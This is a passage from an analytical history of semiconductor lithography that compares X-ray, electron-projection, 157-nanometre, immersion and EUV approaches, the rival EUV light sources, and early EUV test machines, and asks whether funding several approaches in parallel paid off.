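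IBM built the best-documented X-ray facility, in New York state. *IBM advanced lithography facility* (Lesoine and Leavey, 1998) describes its first years. The X-rays came from an electron storage ring, a small particle accelerator, which arrived in 1991. It was the most reliable machine in the building, and was eventually available about 99% of the time. The narrow gap between mask and wafer caused more trouble. Printing lines of 100 nanometres required a gap of 15 micrometres, but dirt on the wafers could be 30 micrometres high, and a single lump could damage the mask. By 1998 IBM was printing one layer of its PowerPC processors with X-rays. The Chip Insider's *IBM using 1X x-ray lithography* (1998) put the alignment error between layers at 50 nanometres, which it considered marginal for features of 150 nanometres.

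Electron projection sends a beam of electrons through a mask and shrinks the image with electron lenses. It can print very fine patterns. A stronger beam exposes the wafer faster but blurs the image, because electrons repel each other. Lucent's version, SCALPEL, used a thin membrane as its mask. PREVAIL, from IBM and Nikon, used a stencil and projected it in small pieces, each a quarter of a millimetre across on the wafer. A 200-millimetre wafer therefore needs about 500,000 exposures, compared with a hundred or fewer on an optical machine. At the 30 wafers an hour that Nikon expected, each exposure would have to take less than a quarter of a millisecond.

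Ion projection works much the same way but uses charged atoms, which are far heavier than electrons and expose the photoresist more efficiently. But reliable ion sources were large and expensive, and beam strength again limited the speed.

The 157-nanometre approach was the most conventional. It still used lenses, but moved to a fluorine laser with a shorter wavelength. Ordinary lens glass absorbs that light, so the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, a crystal that cost $10,000 a kilogram in 2000 (Diefendorff, *Extreme Lithography*, 2000). EUV was a much bigger change because it needed new mirrors, masks and light sources, as well as a vacuum.

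Public figures for spending are patchy. Tech Monitor reported that Sortec, an X-ray consortium of 13 Japanese companies, had spent $19 million on development. Physics Today reported in 1991 that Japanese and German organisations had already built small X-ray rings, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was paying for one at Brookhaven National Laboratory. According to VerWey, DARPA estimated that its lithography programme spent $1 billion between 1991 and 2005. *Routes to future chips converge on EUV* (Spedding, 2002) gives a European figure of about €40 million over three years, covering both EUV and 157-nanometre lithography.

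| Approach | Main backers | Known spending | Furthest result | What stopped or delayed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity X-ray | IBM, NTT, Mitsubishi, Canon, DARPA | $19 million at Sortec; no overall total | Four layers of a test memory chip | Full-size masks, alignment and the narrow gap |
| Electron projection | Lucent, IBM, Nikon; ASML until 2001 | No total published | Nikon machine delivered to the Japanese consortium Selete in June 2003 | Too few wafers an hour |
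| Ion projection | Siemens, later Infineon | No total published | No production machine | Costly ion sources and low speed |
| 157 nanometres | Intel, ASML, Nikon, Canon, Infineon | Hundreds of millions of dollars by toolmakers, by some estimates | Scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.75 | Lens crystals, masks and their protective covers not ready in time |
| EUV | Intel and partners, ASML, Japanese and European consortia | $200 million approved at Intel in 1992, and $250 million from Intel and partners in 1997 | Test machine printing chip patterns by 2001; production in 2019 | Weak light sources and defects in masks |

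### The SEMATECH votes

SEMATECH, a chipmakers' consortium founded in 1987 to sustain American leadership in semiconductors, tried to shorten this list by consensus. From 1996 it ran workshops at which advocates of each approach presented their technical plans, cost estimates and schedules. The participants then gave their recommendations in a survey.

The November 1997 workshop in Colorado Springs ended without choosing a successor to optical lithography. X-ray lithography was the most developed option, but SCALPEL reportedly won an informal poll, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech litho meeting* (1998). VerWey writes that a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth that year, behind X-ray, electron and ion projection, while Diefendorff says SEMATECH considered it the least likely of five candidates to succeed. Cost estimates presented at the workshop ranged from $50 per printed layer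 for ion projection to more than $160 for direct writing with electron beams. The optical machines of the day cost less than $25 per layer.

By December 1998, thirteen months later, the order had changed. About 110 SEMATECH representatives voted EUV the most likely to succeed and put SCALPEL second, according to M. C. Nagel, who argued for EUV in a debate published on Encyclopedia.com. Intel and its partners had been funding EUV since 1997 under their $250 million programme, but their complete test machine did not exist yet. Intel's backing therefore probably had a large influence on the vote. Diefendorff credits Intel with lobbying for EUV at SEMATECH and rallying other companies behind it.

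SEMATECH's advisers recommended that it support only EUV and electron projection, and leave X-ray and ion projection to others. A year later, workshop participants, who until recently had assumed that the industry should settle on one technology, agreed to back several. Electronic Design's *Lithographers Look To EUV And EPL For Future Solutions* explains that optical lithography had already got past 130 nanometres, so different successors might suit different kinds of chip. For features of 50 nanometres and below, the participants still preferred EUV and electron projection. In September 2000 the advisers told the whole industry to concentrate on those two, and repeated the advice in August 2001.

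These votes didn't bind anyone. Eleven months after EUV had come first in a vote, ASML (1999) announced a joint programme to develop SCALPEL, with Motorola and Texas Instruments among the partners. ASML closed its SCALPEL venture in early 2001 because it thought that electron projection was slower and that EUV would last for more generations of chips. Canon announced in late 2000 that it would end its X-ray research. Nikon carried on with electron projection until 2005.

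The expected dates also kept changing. The table shows when people in the industry expected each surviving candidate to be ready for production.

| Date of forecast | 157 nanometres | Electron projection | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 (Diefendorff) | About 2003, with doubts | 2003 | Late 2005 |
| November 2001 (Resor, on Nikon and Canon) | 2005 to 2007 | 2004 | 2007 |
| Early 2004 | After 2007, if ever | A small role, if any | 2009 to 2013 |
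| What happened | Never | Never | 2019 |

In early 2004, *A promising lithography gets stuck* (Geppert, 2004) gave a poor outlook for electron projection. InternetNews' *Intel Puts Chipmaking Technique on the Fast Track* reported that Intel was aiming for EUV in 2009, while the industry's official roadmap listed it for 2013. EUV's supporters had been saying since 2000 that production was five or six years away. Klein found that forecasts for missiles and aircraft usually improved as the work went on, but after four years of work on EUV, its expected date was hardly any closer.

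### How immersion overtook the shortlist

The expected limit of optical lithography also shifted while the new approaches were being developed. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's roadmap put the 45-nanometre node, a generation of chip technology named after a feature size, beyond the reach of optics. The 2003 edition moved the limit to the 32-nanometre node and mentioned that engineers were considering immersion.

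Until then, most companies had expected 157-nanometre machines to come next. In May 2003 Intel, one of their first supporters, dropped them. The main reason was that calcium fluoride, the lens material, splits light into two slightly different paths, which blurs the image. Engineers had blamed stress in the crystal and assumed that a stress-free one would solve the problem, but the effect was part of the material itself. Lens makers could cancel it by combining crystals cut in different directions. However, growing each good crystal took about three months, and the correction delayed development by 6 to 12 months, according to *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003). Intel needed development machines by the end of 2004 and decided they would be late. The masks, and the thin covers that keep dust off them, wouldn't be ready either.

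Schott Lithotec, which made the crystals, disputed this and promised suitable lenses by 2007. But immersion lithography was already emerging as a better option. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that in February 2003 Nikon had presented a plan that included immersion machines, along with test images that showed none of the expected bubble problems.

Immersion was so attractive because it improved resolution by more than a 157-nanometre laser would have, without requiring a new laser or a new type of lens crystal. Resolution gets finer as wavelength divided by numerical aperture falls. The best 193-nanometre lenses working in air had an aperture of 0.93, which gives 208 nanometres. A 157-nanometre machine with the same aperture would have reached 169, but water eventually brought 193-nanometre machines down to 143.

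In January 2004 researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology printed 38-nanometre features with an immersion prototype (LaPedus, *RIT demos 38-nm resolutions with 193-nm immersion*, 2004). A few days later a SEMATECH forum compared seven contenders, including electron projection, EUV and 157-nanometre lithography, and chose immersion for chips up to 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* (2004) called this the conservative choice because it required much smaller changes to manufacturing. Intel's lithography equipment director, Peter Silverman, cautioned that nobody knew what immersion tools would cost (Hogan, *Semiconductor industry ready to take 193-nanometer plunge*, 2004). By August, full-field prototypes were producing good results and the industry expected to start manufacturing with immersion in 2007 (*193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to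 Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds*, 2004).

Lin describes how TSMC's engineers made immersion work on three successive ASML machines, each of which they used to make working circuits. The first printed a single layer of a 90-nanometre chip in 2004. The second handled four critical layers at 65 nanometres. By 2007 the third was processing hundreds of wafers a day at 45 nanometres, with 12 to 18 layers each and fewer than ten defects per wafer. The engineers dealt with bubbles, watermarks and particles that leaked from the part holding the water. They traced the leaks by overlaying the defect maps of many wafers.

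This series strategy took only three rounds in about three years. Each round was short because the engineers were changing a machine that already worked, and they tested it under realistic conditions in a chip factory. By contrast, the 157-nanometre developers had to wait months for a crystal before they could build the next lens.

Immersion lasted much longer than anyone had planned. Once it reached its limit, chipmakers printed each fine layer in several passes. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with immersion and other DUV machines, but nine with EUV. The extra steps were expensive, but they let chipmakers keep improving chips until the first products made with EUV reached customers in 2019.

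### What the parallel spending bought

Companies wanted a fallback in case any one approach failed. Diefendorff doubted that the industry could afford to build both EUV and electron projection machines, but he thought the outcome was uncertain enough to justify developing both. He expected IBM to join the EUV group while continuing its own electron work, and IBM did so in March 2001.

Nikon stopped commercialising electron projection in 2005, too soon for it to serve as insurance against EUV failing. In the same year several researchers said EUV was heading for failure, and one speaker predicted that no one would ever print a wafer for profit with it. EUV then needed another 14 years to be ready. If it had failed in, say, 2012, chipmakers would have had no finished electron projection machine to turn to. Three companies were working on direct writing with many electron beams in 2007, but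 in his own comparison Lin assumed that such a machine would process only 15 wafers an hour, against 100 or more for a good EUV or immersion machine. In practice the backup was immersion with several passes, which cost little to keep available because factories were using it anyway.

Trying several approaches also helped to eliminate the bad ones, though slowly. The calcium fluoride problem is the best example of a fault that only development work could reveal, and it led Intel to leave the 157-nanometre programme before buying production machines. The other failed approaches had drawbacks that were clear from the start, since X-ray masks would have to be full size and electrons in a beam would repel each other. The prototypes tested whether engineers could get round these limits. IBM worked on its storage ring for most of a decade, and Nikon delivered a complete machine, before it was clear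 that the limits could not be overcome.

Shared knowledge is harder to value. Karen Brown, SEMATECH's director of lithography, gave the modest example of a holder for writing patterns on wafer-based masks, which some groups had and others would otherwise have had to invent. IBM's X-ray mask shop later made trial masks for SCALPEL, EUV and ion projection. Canon argued that its X-ray research would give it a head start in EUV, but it had left the EUV race by 2009.

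The approaches differed so much that they could share only some of their work. Nearly every candidate needed its own kind of mask. Photoresists fell into two groups, because EUV and slow electrons stop near the surface of the resist while X-rays and fast electrons pass through it. Some of the most useful knowledge came from ordinary optical lithography. Diefendorff reports that a thin layer of existing 248-nanometre resist worked well in early EUV tests. Immersion reused the lasers and much of the lens technology from earlier optical machines.

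### Was the money spread too thinly?

In 2001 Silverman said that the industry did not have enough resources to develop both EUV and electron projection. The problem was worse for suppliers than for the companies promoting each machine. Resist makers needed 7 to 10 years to recover their research costs, and in 1997 they were still paying for 193-nanometre resists. *Autumn99 perspective* (1999) reported that, after the December 1998 workshop, mask makers might need to be ready for a new technology within five years but didn't know which one. It also described masks as a harder problem than the light source, optics or resist for all four approaches at that workshop. Mask makers risked either wasting money on the wrong technology or delaying the winning one by waiting.

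A rough calculation suggests that concentrating the money on EUV would have helped only a little. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV over 17 years. Adding DARPA's entire $1 billion would have raised that by about a sixth, ignoring inflation and exchange rates. If a 1% cut in development time raises costs by 1% to 2%, the range Graves reported, the extra money would have saved between one and two and a half years. This estimate counts some DARPA money that went to EUV anyway, which makes it too high, but leaves out spending by Nikon, IBM, Lucent and the 157-nanometre developers, which makes it too low. Even a saving of five years would have left EUV nearly a decade behind its original schedule.

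The industry would also have had to choose EUV, and its experts had no reliable way to know they should. If they had funded only the favourite in 1997, they would have picked SCALPEL or X-ray lithography. Congress declined to fund EUV that year, and the research teams stayed together only because Intel paid for them. According to Chip History's *Semiconductor lithography history with Phil Ware*, immersion was still a concept in 2003, and people expected 157-nanometre machines soon.

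Early figures for cost and speed were not much help in choosing a technology either. In 2000 the EUV laboratories estimated that a production machine would cost about $15 million, but the first preproduction machine, ten years later, cost $120 million. Such figures had misled people in an earlier contest too. Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* describes how steppers, which print a wafer one section at a time, first looked hopeless against machines that exposed the whole wafer. A stepper cost $600,000 and handled 11 wafers an hour, while its rival cost $240,000 and handled 40. But steppers left far fewer defects, so a working memory chip cost about a fifth as much to make.

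The analyst G. Dan Hutcheson says he predicted in 1988 that EUV would win. But with many experts backing many technologies, someone was bound to be right, and nobody could tell in advance whom to believe. Intel also picked the winner and stayed with it, but badly misjudged the timing, and didn't use EUV in its own high-volume production until 2023, several years after TSMC and Samsung.

The uncertainty was a good reason to try several approaches while they were cheap, but a weaker reason to carry two of them towards production, since electron projection's speed problem was well known by 2001. The bigger mistake was probably to treat the shortlist as complete. Resor warned in 2001 that programmes run by governments and consortia tend to converge on a single solution, whereas competing companies try more. SEMATECH's workshops compared the candidates that already had sponsors, and the approach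 the industry relied on through the next decade was not among them.

### X-ray lithography returns

Investors are again funding X-ray lithography, one of the losing approaches. Substrate, an American start-up, has raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. Its backers include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for national security. Substrate had no product for sale in November 2025, but it plans to run its own chip factories and compete with TSMC. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, writes that the company's method is very similar to what IBM demonstrated in the early 1990s, although industry experts told him that Substrate had something interesting.

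IBM's experience suggests that a better accelerator would not be enough for Substrate, because IBM's ring was already its most reliable machine. If Substrate, like IBM, prints without a lens that shrinks the image, it will need full-size masks and very accurate alignment, and it will have to show that it can process wafers quickly without damaging the masks. Its $100 million is less than half of what Intel and its partners committed to EUV in 1997, and a tiny fraction of what EUV eventually cost.

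Hutcheson thinks the next chance to bring a new lithography technology into production will come in 2030, because chipmakers have largely fixed their processes until then. To meet that date, he wrote, early production machines would have had to be on their way to factories by late 2025.

Other developers want to use accelerators to make light for EUV machines. Free-electron lasers, which produce light by sending fast electrons through a series of magnets, could replace the tin plasma and leave the rest of the machine mostly unchanged. VerWey's 2024 survey lists them among the sources that researchers had considered for EUV but that no chip factory used. Developers can test a new source without first inventing a new mask or resist, so this approach is cheaper than developing a whole new form of lithography.

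## Two rival light sources for EUV lithography

EUV's developers had already tried several light sources at once, and for about a decade they developed two kinds side by side. This is a fairly clear example of parallel prototyping because both kinds had to send the same light through the same small opening, so one scanner could use either.

At first there were many more candidates for the light source. Schriever, Semprez and colleagues (2012) explain in *Laser-produced plasma versus laser-assisted discharge plasma* that the most compact discharge sources soon reached limits on power and lifetime, while synchrotrons, which are ring-shaped particle accelerators, were far too large and expensive. The two remaining approaches were laser-produced plasma (LPP) and discharge-produced plasma (DPP).

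### How the sources make 13.5-nanometre light

Both sources heat a small amount of material to around 200,000°C. The atoms lose many of their electrons and become a plasma, which gives off EUV light. Early sources used xenon gas, which is clean but radiates mostly near 11 nanometres, so at most about 1% of the input energy became useful light. Developers began switching to tin in 2002. A tin plasma shines brightly at 13.5 nanometres, but tin sticks to the surfaces around it.

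Fomenkov and colleagues describe how an LPP source works. A generator pushes molten tin through a nozzle, and the jet breaks into about 5 million tiny drops a second. Roughly a hundred of these merge into each droplet, which is about 30 micrometres wide. As each droplet crosses the vacuum chamber, a weak laser pulse, called the pre-pulse, spreads it out. A much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser then turns the tin into plasma.

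Without the pre-pulse, most of the main laser's energy would miss the tin. The laser beam is about 100 micrometres wide, according to EEJournal's *EUV Gets Closer to Hitting the Mark*. A round droplet covers only 9% of the beam's area.

Laser power and droplet timing both limit LPP. Tin turns about 5% of the laser's energy into useful light, and the source loses about four-fifths of that light before it reaches the scanner, so 200 watts at intermediate focus requires more than 20 kilowatts of laser power. Droplets have to stay on course to within 2 micrometres, but each explosion disturbs the next droplet. To raise the power, engineers have to make the droplets fly faster so that they are farther apart.

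The hardest problem is probably protecting the collecting mirror from flying tin. Hydrogen gas shields the mirror by slowing the tin down and by reacting with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that pumps can remove. But some of the stannane breaks down and deposits its tin again, and the hydrogen may absorb 20% to 30% of the EUV light. A stronger plasma also heats the hydrogen and thins it between the plasma and the mirror, where it needs to be dense.

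A DPP source sends a pulse of current between two electrodes through a gas or metal vapour, heating it into a plasma. It doesn't need a large laser. The president of Xtreme Technologies, a German company that made discharge sources, told IEEE Spectrum that LPP used about ten times as much electricity to produce the same light.

DPP's weakness is that its electrodes sit right next to the plasma, where they absorb heat, wear away, throw off debris and block some of the light. By 2004, the American laser maker Cymer could remove more than 20 kilowatts of heat from its electrodes. It considered this the limit of known materials and cooling methods, and still too little for mass production, according to Semiconductor Digest's *High-volume manufacturing requirements drive EUV source development* (2005).

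Xtreme's solution was laser-assisted discharge plasma (LDP), a form of DPP that also uses a laser. Two metal discs rotate with their lower edges in baths of liquid tin, which coats them with a thin film. A small laser evaporates some tin from one disc, then a bank of capacitors discharges through the tin cloud between them. The rotation keeps replacing the surface that the discharge wears away, and the laser doesn't have to hit droplets. But the plasma still forms close to metal parts, so heat remained a concern.

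### Ten watts against one

In 2003, discharge sources were far ahead. Hatcher (*EUV sources shape up for competition*, 2003) reported that Xtreme, which was developing both kinds, had 10 watts at intermediate focus from a discharge source and about 1 watt from a laser source. A British company was already building Xtreme's discharge source into a small test machine for developing photoresists. The company had no plans to use laser sources, which it considered too weak and too immature.

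Production needed about 100 watts, however, and Xtreme's Uwe Stamm doubted that discharges would reach that level. He expected 20 or perhaps 30 watts from existing technology. More was possible in principle, he said, but the source would wear out too quickly to be practical. Hatcher suggested that LPP might be the only way to reach production power.

Cymer reached the same conclusion a year later. It had worked mainly on DPP since the 1990s, but in autumn 2004 it chose LPP, partly because it expected chipmakers to keep asking for more power. The requirement had already risen from a few watts in 1996 to 115 watts. By 2007 it was 180 watts for a photoresist that needed twice the dose, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser-produced plasma presents most viable route to EUV lithography* (2007). By 2010 it was 250 watts.

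The table shows the best figures for each kind of source in watts at intermediate focus.

| Date | Discharge sources | Laser sources | Needed for production |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 10 | About 1 | About 100 |
| May 2007 | 10 | 25 in bursts | 115 to 180 |
| 2010 | 34 continuous | 104 in bursts; 10 to 15 at customers | 250 |
| October 2012 | 74 in bursts | 30 sustained in tests; up to 11 at customers | 250 |
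| July 2013 | Ushio had stopped | 55 | 250 |

ASML avoided committing to one type of source for most of this period. Its first full-field EUV test machines, in 2006, used discharge sources designed for 10 watts (Mizoguchi, 2025, *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source*). ASML also agreed to buy several LPP sources from Cymer, with the first delivery due in 2008 (*ASML Selects Cymer for EUV Light Source*). It built six of its next machine, the NXE:3100, five with Cymer's source and one with Xtreme's.

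Late in 2010 the journalist David Lammers reported that ASML was calling its scanners "source neutral". Many analysts had expected Cymer to dominate, but Xtreme was about to reach 30 watts and was opening a factory an hour's drive from ASML's headquarters. Xtreme's owner, the Japanese lamp maker Ushio, had merged it with a rival discharge team by buying Philips's EUV business, as Evertiq's *Ushio acquires Philips' Extreme UV business* describes. Ushio also owned part of the third contender, Gigaphoton in Japan, which was developing LPP, so until 2011 it was paying for both discharge and LPP sources. Alibrandi (2011) explained that Ushio then ended its partnership with Komatsu, Gigaphoton's other owner, because the two might have competed for the same customers.

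### Why the reported watts were misleading

The companies had no standard way of reporting power. A source that fires in short bursts stays cooler than one that runs all day, so its power during a burst can be much higher than a factory would get. Cymer reported 160 watts from a test source that fired only 3% of the time, which averages about 5 watts. Gigaphoton's 104 watts in 2010 also came in very short bursts. Gigaphoton's *Achieved stable 15W EUV output on prototype system* (2013) presented an average of 15 watts as a step forward.

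Chipmakers also need every part of the wafer to receive the same dose. Tin droplets don't all give the same amount of light, so the control system keeps some power in reserve to even out the pulses. This reserve took up nearly 45% of the output in Cymer's first commercial sources.

Forecasts were also unreliable. Cymer expected to reach 100 watts by the end of 2007. In 2009, when it shipped its first source to ASML, it announced 75 watts and expected 100 within the quarter, according to Silicon Semiconductor. But in 2011 its sources at customers' sites were producing up to 10 watts, and they passed 100 only between 2014 and 2016. Xtreme may still have led in continuous power in 2010, although anyone comparing announcements would have thought that LPP was well ahead by then.

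A light source had to be reliable as well as deliver continuous power. The Belgian research centre imec printed its first wafers with Xtreme's source in 2011, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *imec produces first EUV lithography wafer*. The source then broke down so often that Xtreme moved staff onto a major redesign in the first half of 2012. *Progress on Laser Assisted Discharge Produced Plasma (LDP) EUV Light Source Technology* (Apetz, 2012) reports that after the upgrade, the source was available more than 90% of the time in good weeks, and its 13-week average availability passed 75%.

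Apetz, who worked at Xtreme, also claimed to have proved that LDP could exceed 250 watts. A source's power is the energy of each pulse multiplied by the number of pulses a second, after losses. Xtreme had shown that single pulses could carry enough energy. In a separate experiment, Xtreme fired weak pulses in pairs about 10 microseconds apart, which is the time between pulses in a source that fires 100,000 times a second. Neither experiment seems to have tested whether the discs could survive strong pulses at that rate for hours, which was the main doubt about discharge sources. Xtreme's best result from a complete source was 74 watts, in bursts.

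### Why Ushio stopped

Ushio gave up on EUV sources in May 2013, seven months after ASML announced that it would buy Cymer. According to the analyst's note *Ushio (6925)* (2013), Ushio would end its research, sell the related service business to ASML and transfer 30 staff in Germany. The analyst saw ASML's purchase as an endorsement of Cymer's technology, and thought Ushio would benefit from lower costs and less risk of heavy research spending.

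The decision was at least partly commercial. Earlier in 2013 Ushio had reported 45 watts of continuous power, while ASML's LPP sources could reliably deliver 55 watts by July. ASML had promised that its scanners would still accept other companies' sources, but Ushio would have been trying to sell to the owner of its main competitor.

LDP found a use in machines that inspect masks, which need much less light than a scanner. Ushio announced that a customer had accepted its first source for this purpose in July 2019. The source had taken 15 years to develop, according to van Gerven's *Ushio sells its first EUV light source*.

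Gigaphoton continued with LPP for several more years and demonstrated 330 watts. By then ASML owned Cymer and the Japanese scanner makers had left EUV, so Gigaphoton had nobody to sell to. It closed its development site in 2022. Two LPP teams passed 250 watts and no discharge team came close, so LPP probably did have the higher maximum power, and Cymer's success was not due only to better engineers.

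### The rounds that LPP still needed

Cymer was still far from a finished source when it chose LPP in 2004. Its first LPP design used lithium droplets and an excimer laser, similar to the lasers it made for DUV machines. Engineers planned to keep the collecting mirror at 400°C so that lithium would evaporate from it. By 2007 Cymer had replaced the lithium with tin and the excimer laser with a carbon dioxide laser. The table shows the design's progress from then on, using figures from Fomenkov and colleagues and, for 2018, Mizoguchi.

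| Date | Main change | Watts | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | The tin droplet acts as one of the laser's own mirrors | 10 | Stray reflections drained the laser, and nobody could control the shape of the pulse |
| 2011–2012 | A small seed laser makes the pulse, and amplifiers strengthen it | 30 | Only 1% of the laser energy became useful light |
| By 2013 | A pre-pulse spreads out the droplet | 50 | The focusing lenses overheated, and the amplifiers were too weak |
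| From mid-2014 | A fourth amplifier, and mirrors in place of the lenses | 40, later 80 and 100 | The seed pulse was too weak |
| 2015–2016 | A stronger seed laser and stronger amplifiers | 210 for one hour | Parts wore out too quickly |
| 2018 | Further improvements | 250, in steady use | – |

Most of the increase from 10 watts to 50 came from hitting the tin in a better way. The share of laser power that became useful light rose from 0.8% to 2.5%, a factor of about 3.1. The laser power reaching the droplets rose from 8 to 12 kilowatts, a factor of 1.5, which alone would have raised the output only to about 15 watts. The reserve for dose control fell from 45% to 30%, which added a factor of about 1.3. Multiplying the three gives a factor of about 6, or 60 watts, slightly more than Cymer measured.

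Several of the faults in the last column appeared only after engineers had fixed the previous one. The lenses, for example, became a problem only when the laser was strong enough to overheat them. Building ten copies of the 10-watt source, or ten rival versions of it, probably wouldn't have exposed the lens problem any sooner.

Parallel work did help with individual parts. Engineers tested the stronger seed laser on an old three-stage amplifier and developed the new amplifiers separately, then combined the seed laser with the new amplifiers in 2015. They also compared tin targets of different shapes and densities on test sources, where another shape is easy to try.

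Sources also had to run reliably at the required power. Chipmakers wanted 250 watts because they expected it to give 125 wafers an hour, according to the ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*. Cymer had come within 40 watts of this by early 2016, but sources didn't run steadily at 250 until two years later. By Mizoguchi's figures, the collecting mirror lost 0.6% of its reflectivity for every billion pulses in 2015. A source firing 50,000 times a second produces 4.3 billion pulses a day, so a mirror in constant use would have lost about 2.6% a day. By 2020 the daily loss had fallen to about 0.4%. This fits Scherer's view that developers learn about reliability late.

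LPP has kept improving since then. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes sources of more than 500 watts, and in February 2026 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source. Michael Purvis, who leads the technical work on the source, said it met the same requirements as a customer's machine. He saw a reasonably clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000, according to CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026).

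LPP may still reach its own limit, though for a different reason from DPP. Mizoguchi warns that its laser already draws more than a megawatt of electricity, which restricts where chipmakers can build factories. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* that ASML is nonetheless staying with LPP and has turned down a rival source based on a particle accelerator. As van Gerven points out, if the light source's power no longer limits the scanner, newcomers will have to compete on running time, electricity use or cost.

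### What the competing teams added

If the industry had chosen a source in 2003 by comparing watts, it would have chosen the wrong one, which led by a factor of ten. ASML would then have depended on a technology whose best complete source produced 74 watts in bursts in 2012. Continuing to develop LPP was therefore very valuable. But the industry didn't need years of parallel work to see which approach was more promising. Stamm and Cymer looked at what would stop each source from improving, and had identified the heat limit by 2004.

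Their judgement wasn't certain, though. In 2007 Cymer, which was selling the rival type of source, put the ceiling for discharge sources at 30 to 50 watts. Xtreme later exceeded that with its rotating discs, at least in bursts.

The second LPP team may have contributed more than the discharge team. Mizoguchi credits Komatsu's engineers, whose work later moved to Gigaphoton, with inventing the method ASML uses today. In that method, a solid-state laser delivers the pre-pulse and a carbon dioxide laser heats the tin. Gigaphoton was using a second laser in April 2011, a year before Cymer was ready to ship sources with a pre-pulse. Cymer may have arrived at the idea independently. If it didn't, Gigaphoton's work saved Cymer time, even though Gigaphoton's own source never reached a chip factory.

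### Would dropping DPP sooner have saved time?

The best argument for stopping DPP earlier is that LPP was short of money. *ASML customers 'intensify' EUV development* (2013) says ASML brought Cymer's work in-house after a period of under-investment, and Mizoguchi describes Cymer as struggling with the enormous cost. Meanwhile, Ushio was funding an approach that several experts had doubted since 2003.

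The time saved by moving the discharge money to LPP would have depended on the amount, and the discharge teams don't seem to have published a total. Suppose it came to 20% of what LPP cost. LPP took about 14 years to go from Cymer's decision to steady production power. With Graves's elasticities of 1 to 2, moving all of the discharge money in 2004 would have saved 1.2 to 2.3 years. Moving it at the end of 2010 would have saved 0.7 to 1.3 years.

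Even these figures may be too high. Discharge engineers knew about electrodes and pulsed currents, but LPP needed better lasers, droplet generators and mirror protection. Much of the LPP work also had to happen in sequence, so extra staff would have spent some of their time waiting for results.

DPP also gave the rest of the industry a light source to work with before LPP was ready. ASML's test machines had discharge sources in 2006, more than four years before the first NXE:3100 with an LPP source went to a customer. Researchers used that time to learn about masks, photoresists and the scanner itself. Without discharge sources, they would have had to wait or use a very immature LPP source.

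There was also a case for keeping a second light source, because LPP could still have failed. In late 2012 LPP sources at customers' sites gave up to 11 watts, enough for 7 wafers an hour, and ASML's target for 2014 was 69 wafers an hour, according to Laser Focus World's *ASML to buy extreme-UV light-source maker Cymer*. But Ushio's source was a weak fallback. At the article's rate of 18 wafers an hour for 30 watts, its 45 watts would have given about 27, too few for most chipmakers to switch to EUV.

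In hindsight, the best plan was probably to keep making a few small discharge sources for test machines and, from about 2004, to spend most of the money for higher power on LPP. That might have brought production forward by a year or so. To save much more time, Cymer would have had to finish its development rounds faster, and it also had to show that each new source worked on a scanner in a customer's factory.

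## Building the whole EUV machine

A light source can work well on a test bench and still cause trouble inside a scanner. EUV's developers found many faults only after assembling complete machines, and they went through several generations of machine before one was good enough for production. The table shows the main generations but leaves out an intermediate model, the NXE:3350B.

| Machine | Planned date | Actual date | Number built | Wafers an hour |
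|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering Test Stand | Later in 2001 | Early 2001 | 1 | About 0.5 |
| Alpha demo tool | 2004 | 2006 | 2 | Very few; about 3,000 wafers in total by 2010 |
| NXE:3100 | 2009 | 2010 | 6 | Up to 7 |
| NXE:3300B | 11 machines in 2013 | 3 machines in 2013 | 8 by the end of 2014 | Up to 50 after upgrades |
| NXE:3400B, for mass production | 2009 | 2017 | 38 by mid-2019 | 125 to 140 |

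### The Engineering Test Stand

Intel and its partners paid three American national laboratories to build the Engineering Test Stand, the first EUV machine that could print an area the size of a large chip. *System integration and performance of the EUV engineering test stand* (Tichenor, Ray-Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2001) describes how the laboratories developed the machine's three main subsystems in parallel: the light source with its steering mirrors, the mirrors that project the pattern, and the moving stages.

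The laboratories wanted the machine running six months early, and relied mainly on doing work in parallel. They installed a first set of projection mirrors while a supplier finished a better set, and began with a 40-watt laser while they developed one of 1,700 watts. Engineers used dead weights in place of the mirrors to test the vibration isolation before the mirrors were ready. They also removed a troublesome device that kept the cables from tugging on the stage, because the first tests needed only slow movements.

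These shortcuts produced images sooner but postponed some of the work. The team planned to install the better mirrors later in 2001, but *Lithographic Evaluation of the EUV Engineering Test Stand* (Lee, Tichenor and colleagues, 2002) still listed them as a future upgrade.

Assembling the machine exposed a problem with the vacuum. Engineers had worked hard to keep out oily vapours, which leave carbon on the mirrors. The remaining gas was mostly water vapour, which oxidised the mirrors only under EUV light. Adding ethanol stopped the oxidation but let carbon build up from the remaining traces of oil. Testing the mirrors or the vacuum chamber separately would not have revealed this problem. Mirror contamination was still a serious concern five years later. Kemp and Wurm (2006), in *EUV lithography*, report that the longest published test implied a mirror lifetime of 726 hours of exposure, when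 production machines needed 30,000.

The machine also had to print while the mask and the wafer were both moving. Their speeds and directions have to match to about one part in 100,000, or the lines blur. Engineers printed test patterns and found that the mirrors magnified the image by 82 parts per million more than intended, and that the wafer had to travel at a slight angle to compensate for a misalignment. They corrected both errors by adjusting the stages' motion.

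The light source was partly responsible for some blur that looked like a stage problem. With the 40-watt laser, exposures took so long that the stages could drift or vibrate before they finished. A 500-watt laser made exposures up to 30 times faster, but each field, the area printed in one scan, still took about four minutes. A 200-millimetre wafer holds about 30 fields, so printing a full wafer would have taken about two hours.

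Even with the whole machine, the cause of a fault was not always clear. Fine lines had less contrast than simulations predicted, and Lee and colleagues could only list possible reasons, including stage drift, the photoresist and an overly favourable model of the mirrors.

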